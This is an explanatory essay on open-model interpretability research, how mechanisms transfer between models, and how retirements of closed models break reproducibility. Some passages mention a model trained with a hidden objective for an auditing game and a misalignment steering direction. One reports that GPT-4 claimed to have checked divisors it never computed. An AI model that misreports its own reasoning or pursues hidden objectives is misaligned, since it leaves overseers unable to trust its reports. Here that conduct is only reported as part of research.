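Four of the eight runs at that last checkpoint produced most of the gain, reaching between 59.0% and 77.5%. The average change also varied widely across twelve mid-training checkpoints, from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three. Random rewards can therefore help with problems a model has never seen, as Chen and colleagues argued, but not reliably, which fits what Wu and colleagues saw in Qwen.

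Mao and colleagues then trained the last pretraining checkpoint and the first mid-training checkpoint on the same responses with the same random rewards. With responses from the mid-training model, the earlier checkpoint gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. The number of wrong answers that happened to earn a reward was the same for both, so Chen and colleagues' account can't explain the difference, which must have come from a change in the model itself.

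Mid-training introduced a mixture of higher-quality text and task-specific material, which is the obvious candidate to explain why random rewards work. Because Ai2 has published the mixture, a researcher could remove the mathematics, rerun those 5 billion tokens of mid-training from the last pretraining checkpoint, and see whether random rewards still work.

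## Whether findings from small open models hold for larger ones

Pythia could not be used for that experiment. It has no mid-training stage, and its largest model can hardly do primary-school maths, so random rewards would have little ability to bring out. Critics of small open models can object more generally that most people want interpretability research to explain the systems they use or worry about, and that Pythia is very different from those systems.

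The largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Training it took about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴, roughly 270 times as many. EleutherAI also didn't train Pythia to follow instructions, to reason at length before answering or to use tools as an agent. Researchers can fine-tune it to refuse requests, but they would be studying refusal in a model that misunderstands many of them. They can't use it to study how models cheat on programming tasks, because it can hardly program.

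Small models may also lack some abilities entirely. Kendiukhov (2025) explains in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* that a model can score at chance on difficult tasks until its pretraining has gone far enough, then improve suddenly. Some researchers attribute these jumps to measures such as accuracy, which give no credit for getting closer to the right answer, but others have found jumps with continuous measures too. If the jumps are due to the choice of measure, a small model might contain early signs of an ability that its accuracy doesn't reflect, but otherwise it may contain no signs of that ability.

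### A task on which every Pythia model was at chance

In a false belief task, John puts a shovel in a toolbox and leaves, and someone else moves the shovel to a van. A model that tracks what John knows should continue "John looks for the shovel in the" with "toolbox". If John saw the shovel being moved, the model should give "van" the higher probability. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) compared the probabilities of the two places in 192 passages of this kind. They tested checkpoints of Olmo 2 models and similarly sized Pythia models.

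Pythia models of every size performed at chance. So did the smallest Olmo 2 model, although it had trained on far more text. Only the 7B and 13B Olmo 2 models improved, and only late in the main stage of pretraining. Their improvement across checkpoints is better evidence that more text helps than a comparison with Pythia. The two suites also differ in other ways, so comparing them can't show that more text alone would have helped Pythia.

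Even these models responded partly to the verb in the last sentence, and not only to what John knew. When John had missed the move, they did better than chance if the sentence said that he "thinks" the shovel is somewhere, but worse than chance if it said that he "looks for" it. "Thinks" also made them more likely to choose the old location when John had seen the move.

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open-weight models on the same passages and found that 14 were sensitive to what a character knew. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. The best models reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people.

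Researchers can study how a model solves a task only if the model can solve it, which rules out Pythia's checkpoints for the task in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026). The paper mainly used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. It found attention heads in the middle layers that track whether a representation, such as a belief, differs from the current state of the world, and separate heads in later layers that retrieve the answer. The mechanism does not appear to be specific to reasoning about minds, although the paper leaves open whether the model also has some computations specific to beliefs.

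The case counts against Pythia more than against fully open models in general, because Olmo 2 13B, which also has public training data and checkpoints, was among the best of the 41 models.

### What it means for two models to share a mechanism

When a small model does have the behaviour, researchers still need to know which parts of a finding to expect in other models. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the fifth head in layer 3 to do the same job in another model. Trott's *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* proposes five ways in which mechanisms may correspond. The table applies them to induction heads.

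| Respect | Example of a claim that could hold in several models |
|---|---|
| Function | Some heads copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word |
| Position | These heads are about halfway through the layers |
| Development | They form after about 2 billion tokens of training |
| Relation | They use information from earlier heads that attend to the previous word |
| Configuration | Their weights lie in the same region of the space of possible weights |

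Trott argues that two circuits must match in function to count as doing the same thing, and that other similarities make the comparison more convincing. For induction heads, earlier studies support every kind of claim in the table except the last.

Trott then tested position and development on simpler heads, which attend to the previous token. For each head, the measure was its average attention from each token to the one before:

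R = Σ A(i, i − 1) / (n − 1)

Here A(i, i − 1) is the attention from token i to the token before it, n is the number of tokens in the sentence, and the sum starts at the second token. In a four-token sentence with attention values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, R is 0.7.

Trott used Pythia models from 14M to 410M parameters, each trained repeatedly with different random seeds. In every run, these heads appeared at around step 1,000. The curves of the strongest head's attention over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and reached higher peaks. The heads' positions varied much more, both between seeds and between sizes.

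The conditions of this test favoured a positive result, because the heads are simple and the models are closely related. The test also measured only where the heads attended, not what they contributed to predictions, and the largest model had 410 million parameters. It gives researchers a way to state what they expect to carry over, but little evidence about whether a complicated mechanism in Pythia also exists in a current chat model.

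Trott argues that researchers would still need a theory to describe how models differ even if software could map the circuits of every new model automatically, though such software might reduce the need to generalize. Outsiders also have a more practical reason to generalize. They can't run such software on a closed model, so anything they believe about its circuits has to come from other models or from the company.

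### The same parts with different strengths

Tigges and colleagues found that the steps of a circuit can stay the same across Pythia models of different sizes. Gao and Gao found that a circuit for learning labels from examples also had the same main parts across three model families, in Qwen3 4B, SmolLM3 3B and Llama 3.2 3B. But the heads that copy matching labels were in layers 21 to 29 of 36 in Qwen, and spread over the second half of the model in Llama. When no label had appeared twice in the prompt, Qwen usually gave no label, whereas Llama gave one on 67% of such prompts.

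Gao and Gao also found the same parts in all four sizes of Qwen3 they examined. But the models behaved differently when the labels were ordinary words with their meanings swapped, so that sentences about animals were labeled "food" and sentences about food were labeled "animal". The table shows how strongly each model preferred the label that matched the examples. The figures are differences in log-probability, so 0 means no preference and 1.05 means the label was almost three times as likely as the other.

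| Qwen3 model | Labels match their meanings | Meanings swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 2.18 | −0.03 |
| 1.7B | 3.30 | 0.14 |
| 4B | 5.40 | 0.35 |
| 8B | 6.74 | 1.05 |

In the smallest model, the examples and the meanings of the words had about equal influence, so the model favored neither label when the labels were swapped. In larger models, the heads that copy matching labels had a greater combined effect, as did the heads that suppress the influence of word meanings. Someone who studied only the 0.6B model could have identified the right kinds of heads and still wrongly predicted that the 8B model would ignore swapped labels.

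The circuit also persisted after further training. Gao and Gao identified 189 heads in the Qwen3 4B base model and tested the same heads in the chat version. When they replaced the other heads' normal contributions, these heads kept 79% of the chat model's tendency to follow the examples. This is encouraging for research on base models, though labelling short sentences is much simpler than most of what chat models learn in post-training.

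### Carrying a tool from one model to another

A more direct test is to build a tool in one model and use it in another. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* with 11 chat models from five families, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters. They used each model as the source for each of the others, which gave 110 pairs.

For each pair, they ran the same unlabelled prompts through both models and fitted a linear map between their activations:

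y = xA + b

Here x is the source's activation for a prompt, y is the target's, and A and b are the matrix and vector the researchers fit. They then passed the source's activations for labelled examples through the map and built the tool from the results, without using the target's own labels.

One tool was a correctness direction. Using 50 multiple-choice questions, Armstrong and colleagues subtracted the average activation for wrong answers from the activation for the right one, and averaged the differences. To answer a new question, they chose the option whose activation pointed furthest in that direction. Another tool was a sentiment probe, built from 50 positive and 50 negative film reviews. For the correctness direction, they measured recovery:

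recovery = (accuracy with the carried tool − accuracy without a tool) / (accuracy with the target's own tool − accuracy without a tool)

Qwen2.5 7B, for example, scored 52% on the ARC science questions without a tool and 78% with its own correctness direction, a gain of 26 points. A carried direction that scored 75% would gain 23 points, so its recovery would be 23/26, or 88%.

| Prompts used to fit the map | Recovery on ARC | Recovery on TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
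|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and prompts from the task | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Ordinary questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Maths problems only | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| No map, random direction | −150% | −6% | 52.2% |

TruthfulQA tests whether models avoid common misconceptions. The best carried probes matched the targets' own sentiment probes, which averaged 89.5%. The ARC figure of 88% is less certain, with a 95% interval of 66% to 101%.

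The choice of prompts mattered because a map can carry only the parts of a direction along which its prompts vary. Suppose a tool's direction is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, and the prompts vary only along the first number. The map can carry the 3 but not the 4, so it covers 3/5, or 0.6, of the direction. The ordinary questions included 600 from ARC itself, but without the candidate answers that the correctness direction is used to compare. These questions covered only 0.58 of that direction on average, and adding prompts with answers raised the figure to 0.83.

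These results are good evidence that the models represent correctness and sentiment in corresponding ways, since random directions did not work. They also have a practical use. With 10 unlabelled reviews added to the map's prompts, a sentiment probe carried over to the target model was 9 points more accurate than one built there from 10 labelled reviews.

But Armstrong and colleagues used both tools only to read activations, never to change the model's behaviour, so the results don't show that the target model uses the information. They also didn't test circuits or sparse autoencoder features. Syed (2026), which they cite, found that a misalignment direction mapped between model families changed behaviour, but random directions changed it about as much. Poorly chosen prompts might explain that result, but Armstrong and colleagues didn't retest the direction.

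A direction must also work in the source model before researchers can transfer it to another. They can't extract a direction for tracking false beliefs from a model that doesn't track them. Pythia was not among the 11 models Armstrong and colleagues studied. Even among those 11, the two smallest models' own correctness directions brought little or no improvement on ARC, so the researchers excluded those two models as targets on that test.

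Fitting the map also requires the target model's activations, so an outsider can't use this method to transfer a probe from an open model to Claude or GPT-6. Anthropic or OpenAI could do it privately, which gives some support to Upadhyay and colleagues' proposal that companies release small models for outsiders to study. The company would still have to apply the tool to its own model and report the result.

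### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers who need a more capable model than Pythia, but need only open weights, can use one that is close to the best closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a public closed model first reached the best open-weight scores on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which combines several benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, which put it 93 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to score that high. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score overall, 368.

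Epoch AI used a different index and averaged the lag over every day from January to late May 2026. It found that open models trailed closed ones by four months, or 8 points, which it compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It counted an open model as having caught up unless the closed one was significantly better. When it required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the gap grew to six months.

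Both estimates may be too low. Companies can hold stronger unreleased models, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, which suggests that their developers tune them more heavily to the public tests. Lambert warns in Interconnects that an average can hide a very different result on a single test. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that open-weight models were six to seven months behind on cybersecurity, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months on reasoning about photos of furniture assembly.

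Models with similar overall scores can still differ in specific abilities. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, which are small enough for many university groups to study, had matched GPT-5 on its main index. On its test of factual knowledge and avoiding made-up answers, they scored −42 and −45, while two GPT-5 versions scored −10. A study of how Gemma recalls facts might therefore be a poor guide to how GPT-5 does so.

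Fully open models are further behind. According to Ai2 (2025), Olmo 2 32B became the first fully open model to beat both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini in March 2025. GPT-4o mini was already eight months old and was the small, cheap version of OpenAI's main model, so the gap to the best closed models was wider. The three models at the top of Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index*, Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3.1 32B and Apertus 70B, have at most about 70 billion parameters, while Ergo has about 1.1 trillion.

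The gap is wider partly because the companies behind the strongest open-weight models don't publish enough about their data, as Mozilla found in its survey of notable releases. Fully open models therefore come mostly from non-profits and public institutions, which probably have much less computing power. They also have less training text to choose from, because they can include only what they may legally redistribute.

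## How closed models change and disappear under published research

Researchers who want to study the most capable models usually have to use closed ones, and they can't keep a copy of what they studied. The provider may later replace or shut down the model, or change the software around it. Michaelov and colleagues describe two resulting problems. A model's name may not identify the version that produced an answer, and the answer may not come from the model at all.

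### What a model's name leaves out

One paper calls the uncertainty about versions the versioning problem. When it was written, OpenAI offered three dated snapshots of GPT-4o, and the default could change whenever the company released another. A paper that reports results for "GPT-4o" therefore doesn't identify a single model. Versions of ChatGPT are even harder to identify. OpenAI changes ChatGPT regularly, has not always announced the changes, and doesn't always give them to everyone at once, so two people who ask the same question on the same day may be using different versions.

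The other parts of a product create a credit assignment problem that can affect even simple tests. Michaelov and colleagues, for example, cite a system that became better at arithmetic once its developers connected the model to a calculator. Refusals raise the same problem because they may come from a separate classifier rather than the main model. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* that providers restrict some requests about biology, chemistry and nuclear technology, typically by running smaller classifiers alongside the main model.

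If a closed model's answer changes between March and June, an outsider can't tell whether the provider changed the model, the hidden system prompt or a filter. A dated model name helps only if everything around the model also stays the same. A cloud service or reseller may also use different default settings from the provider, or even supply a different model from the one it advertises. With open weights, researchers avoid these problems by running a known file themselves.

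### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known evidence that a closed model had changed came from Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*. They compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which OpenAI then offered as snapshots. In one test, they asked the models to think step by step about whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

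Chen and colleagues asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether numbers such as 17,077 were prime. The square root of 17,077 is about 130.7, so it is prime if none of the 31 primes up to 127 divides it. The March version set out this method and answered correctly. The June version wrote only "No", and GPT-4's average response shrank from 821 characters to 4. The March version of GPT-3.5 tended to begin with "No" and then conclude that the number was prime, which Chen and colleagues counted as wrong.

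Many readers took the paper as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, noticed that all 500 numbers in the paper's test were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. They tested the same versions on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of these prime as well, and the June version called almost all of them composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction.

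The models mostly did not carry out the steps they described. When asked whether 19,997 was prime, the March version of GPT-4 listed the primes it needed to test and stated that none divided the number, but it did no division. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were guessing, and that the updates had only changed which answer they guessed.

Chen and colleagues later revised their test to include 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy now fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. If its scores on primes were the same as before, its scores on composites must have been about 70% in March and almost 100% in June:

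March: (97.6 + 70.4) / 2 = 84.0

June: (2.4 + 99.8) / 2 = 51.1

The June figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account, since a model that labels every number composite gets half the answers right. The March figures don't, because a model that nearly always answers "prime" could not correctly identify 70% of composites. The choice of numbers probably explains the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor left out composites with a factor below 30, so that a model couldn't succeed by, for example, checking the last digit. Only about one in twenty composites in their range (1,000 to 20,000) has no such factor. The March version may have correctly identified many of the easier composites and answered "prime" for the rest.

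### Changed behaviour or lost ability

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what a model can do from what it does in response to a particular prompt. In their account, a model acquires its capabilities in pretraining, which is too expensive to repeat for an update. Fine-tuning is much cheaper, so companies do it regularly, and it can bring out or suppress those capabilities. An update could therefore change a model's answers a great deal without removing any ability.

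Chen and colleagues' other results, most of which they added when they revised the paper, mainly support this view.

| Test of GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy programming problems, code run exactly as written | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| The same problems, after removing any text around the code | 52.0% | 70.0% |
| Counting "happy numbers", when told to reason step by step | 83.6% | 35.2% |
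| Counting "happy numbers", without that instruction | 27.0% | 32.0% |
| Opinion poll questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Questions answered with a Wikipedia search program | 1.2% | 37.8% |

The June version had begun putting formatting marks around its code, which stopped the programs from running. Once Chen and colleagues removed the marks, the June version did better than the March version. The search program accepted only replies in a certain format, which the March version often failed to use even when it had found the answer.

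A happy number is one that eventually reaches 1 if you keep replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits. Without an instruction to reason, the March and June versions counted these numbers about equally badly. The instruction raised the March version's score by 56.6 points and the June version's by only 3.2, so the main change was in how the model responded to the instruction.

A score can also hide changes in individual answers. GPT-4's accuracy on the medical questions fell by about 4 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Some of that could be chance, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Chen and colleagues tested this using GPT-3.5 and the opinion poll. Two runs of the March version disagreed on 2.8% of questions and two runs of the June version on 7.0%, but the March and June versions disagreed on 27%. A social scientist who used GPT-3.5 to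 simulate survey answers could have reached different conclusions depending on the month.

When a closed model's behavior changes, outside researchers may be unable to identify the cause. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of 100 sensitive questions in March and 5% in June. Chen and colleagues thought OpenAI had probably added a stronger "safety layer", but they could not tell whether that meant further training or a separate filter.

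Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the study gave no good evidence of lost ability, but this does not show that no ability was lost. Their explanation assumes that the March and June versions came from the same pretrained model, which outsiders could not check. If the weights had been open, researchers could have compared them directly and looked for the relevant information in each version's activations.

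The distinction is also less helpful for repeating a published experiment, because the original prompts may stop working either way. In slides from October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that people needed slightly different prompts to bring out the same capability. Willison (2023), a software developer who also doubted that GPT-4 had become less capable, thought the lack of release notes might be the more important problem.

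Chen and colleagues could make this comparison only because OpenAI was still running both snapshots. The company has since retired all four versions they tested. Chen and colleagues published the models' responses, so anyone can still check the scoring, but nobody can find out whether a different prompt would have restored the June version's performance on primes.

### From Codex to GPT-5

Providers retire a model in two steps. They first announce that they will withdraw it (deprecation), then make it unavailable on a set date (shutdown). The table shows some retirements since 2023, with dates from OpenAI's *Deprecations* and Dong and colleagues' list.

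| Model | Release | Shutdown | Full months available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (code-davinci-002) | March 2022 | March 2023 | About 12 |
| text-davinci-003, a successor to GPT-3 | November 2022 | January 2024 | 13 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 version | March 2023 | September 2024 | 18 |
| GPT-4.5 preview | February 2025 | July 2025 | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first version | June 2024 | October 2025 | 16 |
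| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | January 2026 | 22 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | March 2023 | March 2026 | 36 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | June 2023 | October 2026 | 40 |
| GPT-5, first dated version | August 2025 | Due 11 December 2026 | 16 |

Codex was OpenAI's model for writing computer code, and many researchers had built experiments on it. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would shut Codex down three days later. The company also lists a January 2024 shutdown for the Codex model code-davinci-002, so some users may have kept access for longer. It withdrew the original GPT-3 models that month too.

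GPT-4 lasted much longer. OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the last day for the June 2023 version, and its current list of upcoming shutdowns no longer includes that model. The first dated version of GPT-5 was still available on 5 December 2026, six days before its planned shutdown. OpenAI had already withdrawn the chat and coding versions of GPT-5 in July. The remaining versions of GPT-4o are due to shut down on 14 January 2027.

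Retirements of closed models also affect research on open ones. Cunningham and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe features in Pythia, and OpenAI has since retired every 2023 version of GPT-4. The auditing program in the Pando experiments relied on GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1 in January 2027 and GPT-5.1 in April.

Once a model is no longer available, researchers have to rely on saved outputs. In October 2026, a user of OpenAI's community forum was looking for old outputs and logs from the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, two years after it was shut down. Access can also end for reasons other than retirement. Dong and colleagues mention that the US government suspended access to Anthropic's Fable model.

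### How many language papers rely on retired models

Dong and colleagues measured how model retirements affected natural language processing, the field that uses these models most directly. They collected all 74,029 papers with readable text published from 2018 to 24 June 2026 in the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive. An open-weight Gemma model read each paper and listed the models its authors had run, leaving out those they had only cited. Dong and colleagues then matched the closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to the companies' retirement dates.

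| Papers that used | Number | Share of papers using major closed models |
|---|---|---|
| At least one closed model from the three companies | 20,575 | 100% |
| At least one version since deprecated | 14,723 | 71.6% |
| At least one version already shut down | 7,067 | 34.3% |
| Only closed models already shut down | 1,348 | 6.6% |

The 71.6% figure covers all papers affected by a retirement announcement, including those whose models were still available on the date of the audit. The 34.3% figure is more relevant to how many experiments had become impossible to repeat, but many of those papers had used several closed models, so researchers could still rerun part of the work. Only the 1,348 papers in the last row had lost every closed model they used from the three companies.

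The extraction seems reliable. Dong and colleagues manually checked 425 of the extracted models and found an average accuracy of 94.6%. A second open-weight model, Qwen, agreed with Gemma's extractions 96.7% of the time. Matching the names to retirement dates was harder because only 14% of the 56,359 mentions of closed models gave an exact snapshot. Most of the others gave a broader name such as "GPT-4", and nearly 30% of all mentions could not be matched to any dated release.

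For the broader names, Dong and colleagues used the retirement dates of the whole model family, reasoning that companies usually retire a family all at once. OpenAI didn't quite do this with GPT-4, the model named in the most papers. It withdrew the March 2023 version seven months before the June one, so a paper that said only "GPT-4" could have used a version that was still available on the date of the audit or one that OpenAI had already withdrawn.

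The audit also counts every use of a model equally. A paper that used GPT-4 to rephrase a few test questions counts the same as one that studied GPT-4 throughout, although losing the model would damage the second much more. But the audit leaves out other closed providers and the mentions it could not match, so Dong and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds.

The audit's figures for shutdowns are now too low, because its cut-off came four months before OpenAI retired the last of the original GPT-4 models, which 6,513 papers had named. Another 6,502 had named GPT-4o. These are the two most common closed models in the field's literature, and if OpenAI keeps to its schedule, neither will be available through the standard API by mid-January 2027.

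### Medical papers that outlast their models

Medical journals often take longer to publish than computing conferences, so a model can disappear before the paper about it comes out. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) searched the abstracts of biomedical papers from 2022 to early 2026 for language models used in the research. They then compared publication dates with retirement dates for the 50 most common models, which accounted for 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers.

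For 41.6% of the mentions, the model had already been withdrawn by the publication date (2.9%) or was due to be withdrawn within two years of it. The problem was worse for some models. A third of the 172 papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out after Anthropic had withdrawn it, so readers could not have checked those results even on the day of publication.

These figures have different gaps from those for language research. Wolfrath and colleagues read only abstracts, so they may have missed versions given only in the full paper. They excluded papers that said only "ChatGPT" or "Claude", so the least precise papers are missing. They also counted GPT-4o, with about 1,300 mentions, as having no retirement date. OpenAI has since set one for January 2027, which puts every paper on GPT-4o from mid-January 2025 onwards within the two-year limit, so the true share must be higher than 41.6%.

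Their own method faces the same risk. They used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to read the abstracts, through Microsoft's Azure service, and OpenAI will withdraw that version from its own API in January. Dong and colleagues used an open-weight model for the same kind of work and recorded the exact file, so other researchers can repeat their extraction as long as someone keeps a copy.

### What happened when researchers reran the experiments

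*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) reports an attempt to reproduce published results. The study started with 85 papers from two major software engineering conferences in 2024, of which 69 had used OpenAI's models. Of those 69, 18 seemed to have published enough code and data for another team to use, but closer inspection showed that only five had.

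The researchers ran each of the five experiments up to 30 times, stopping early if the cost reached about $500. They counted a published result as reproducible if it fell within the middle 95% of their own results. None of the five papers was reproducible on every measure. The table gives one result from each paper.

| Task | Measure | Published result | Range in the reruns | Verdict on the whole paper |
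|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating code | Correct translations from Python | 79.9% | 45.6–55.3% | Not reproduced |
| Summarizing code | Score for Python summaries | 16.38 | 14.51–15.49 | Not reproduced |
| Writing text-search patterns | Patterns equivalent to the correct one | 11.8% | 7.5–9.2% | Mostly not reproduced |
| Finding security flaws | Precision with one prompt | 75.2% | 53.1–81.5% | Mostly reproduced |
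| Sorting log messages | Score on one set of logs | 0.953 | 0.952–0.953 | Mostly reproduced |

The purpose of the summarizing paper was to show that adding certain information to the prompt improved on an existing method. In the reruns, the new method was still slightly better for Java but worse for Python and PHP, which reversed the original conclusion for those two languages.

A successful rerun could also mean less than it seems. The security paper reported a precision of 75.2%, which is the share of the model's warnings that were correct. That figure was reproducible mainly because precision varied so much between runs that 55% or 80% would also have passed.

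The failures don't prove that OpenAI's models had changed, either. Three of the papers did not specify which version they used, and a fourth named the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo but did not specify it in its published code. Angermeir and colleagues had to choose a version in all four cases, and in three they used one from January 2024. Those reruns were therefore closer to replications on a related model than to reproductions. Because the original versions were uncertain or gone, nobody can tell how much of the drop from 79.9% to about 50% in code translation came from a different model and how much from a different setup.

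Most papers failed for more ordinary reasons. Of the original 85 papers, 35 had no published code or data, and another 15 had too little to recover the experiment. Among the 18 that had looked promising, six were missing essential files and six had version problems with other software they needed. Five depended on retired models, the only obstacle specific to commercial models. Dong and colleagues overstate the result when they cite this study as showing that none of 85 papers on OpenAI's models could be reproduced. Angermeir and colleagues were able to test only five.

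Official checks had not caught many of these faults. The conferences had given some papers a badge for reusable materials, but about half of those papers no longer met the requirements a year later. In *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025) similarly found from 640 papers that badges often showed that materials existed but did not guarantee that they would run. Using an open-weight model would have protected these studies from model retirements, but a missing script would still have prevented another team from reproducing them.

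## Whether a model version can be kept fixed

Authors can fix missing files themselves, but only the provider can keep a closed model available. Some providers now offer dated versions, give notice before shutting a model down and promise to store old weights. Researchers who use open-weight models depend less on such promises, although the same weights can still produce different text on another computer.

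### Snapshots and notice periods

A dated snapshot lets researchers name the exact model version they used and lets others run it until the provider withdraws it. The table shows how much warning two companies give before withdrawing a model, according to OpenAI and Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.

| Company | Type of model | Minimum notice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Generally available | 6 months |
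| OpenAI | Chat, coding and deep-research variants | 3 months |
| OpenAI | Preview | Can be as short as 2 weeks |
| Anthropic | Publicly released | 60 days |

OpenAI may give less notice for safety or compliance reasons, but its policy is still a clear improvement on the three days' notice it gave Codex users in 2023.

Six months is enough time to finish an experiment already under way, but it does little to help someone who reads the paper a year later. Anthropic announced on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and retired it on 30 November. A team that submitted a paper on that model in October could have lost access before the reviewers replied. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for some of the Claude models they host, so a version may stay available longer there.

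A model can also remain available after its provider removes settings that an experiment depends on. Claude models from version 4.7 onwards reject any temperature other than the default, and the version of Anthropic's API dated 21 October 2026 rejects the temperature setting for every model. OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning, and from 6 January 2027 even existing customers won't be able to start new jobs. After that, outsiders won't be able to use the service to repeat a study that involved fine-tuning an OpenAI model, even if the original model is still running.

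OpenAI says that some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date. They have to ask the sales team, so a researcher can't count on this option when planning a study.

### Preserving weights without offering access

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models that see significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It acknowledges that retiring models restricts research on them, and wants to be able to make past models available again.

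Anthropic does not promise to make its stored models available to the public. It describes storing the weights as low-cost, whereas the cost and complexity of serving models to the public rise roughly in proportion to their number. Storing a model instead of deleting it therefore helps Anthropic's own researchers a great deal, but outsiders can't use the model until the company decides to run it again.

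Claude Opus 3 is the exception. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that Anthropic retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it in its app for paying subscribers. Researchers can also request API access, which Anthropic says it intends to grant liberally. The API is better for repeating an experiment because the app may add components that the original study did not use.

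Anthropic did not commit to doing this for other models. It has since retired seven more, including Sonnet 4.5, the model used in the Jacobian lens measurements described earlier. Anthropic can still repeat those measurements if it has kept its promise, but outsiders can't even prompt the model through the company's API, where requests to retired models fail.

The promise may not cover experimental models either. Anthropic never released the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that it trained to have a hidden objective for its auditing game, and that version was probably not in significant internal use. Anthropic also did not promise to preserve the filters, system prompts and serving software that surrounded a model, so a revived model might not behave as it did before.

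Michaelov and colleagues write that providers could reduce the problem by letting users choose an exact version, keeping old versions available long enough for most comparisons, and giving trustworthy assurances that they have done both. They know of no provider that does all of this.

### What reporting checklists can repair

Authors can at least record what they used. Dong and colleagues propose that papers give the exact snapshot of each closed model, and add four items for models that run on someone else's servers:

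- The provider, the access route, and any memory, web search or other tools that were active
- Whether the provider had announced a retirement date, and when the authors checked
- A plan for what others can do after the model's retirement
- The number of calls, the amount of text and the approximate cost

The third item is the most useful because authors have to think about the model's retirement while they can still run it. They can publish the model's raw outputs, report results for a named open-weight substitute, or state that exact repetition will become impossible.

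Readers who have the raw outputs can check the scoring and look for patterns that the authors missed, but, as with the prime-number test, they can't try a new prompt. An open-weight substitute lets them try to replicate the finding. A statement that repetition will be impossible only warns them.

The requirements in Michaelov and colleagues' checklist depend on the type of claim a paper makes. Authors don't have to show that the model is stable for an existence proof, but if they make a general claim about a model's behaviour, they must say whether readers can use an identical version. Readers normally can't if the model is behind an app or API, unless the provider guarantees that the whole system is stable. If readers can't use an identical version, the authors must justify their choice of model. Authors who use open weights should give a link and a download date.

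The two groups disagree about enforcement. Michaelov and colleagues consider an unjustified claim about a closed model valid grounds for rejecting a paper. Dong and colleagues want reviewers to treat their checklist items only as reporting requirements, partly because demanding more experiments or more expensive models would penalize groups with little money. Each position is reasonable for its own checklist, since the first covers whether the evidence supports a claim and the second covers whether the authors described their methods.

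Angermeir and colleagues had to guess which model version several software engineering papers had used. Better reporting would have helped, but it would not have restored the retired models that other papers depended on, and it can't supply version numbers that authors never recorded.

### Why the order of addition matters

With open weights, a researcher can keep the file and run it indefinitely. The file fixes the numbers in the model but not the way a computer adds them up. Computers store most fractions and large numbers approximately, so the result of a sum can depend on its order. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic:

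(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Near 100 million, the 32-bit format can represent only multiples of 8, so the computer rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000 and the 1 is lost. In the second line, the large numbers cancel first, so the 1 remains.

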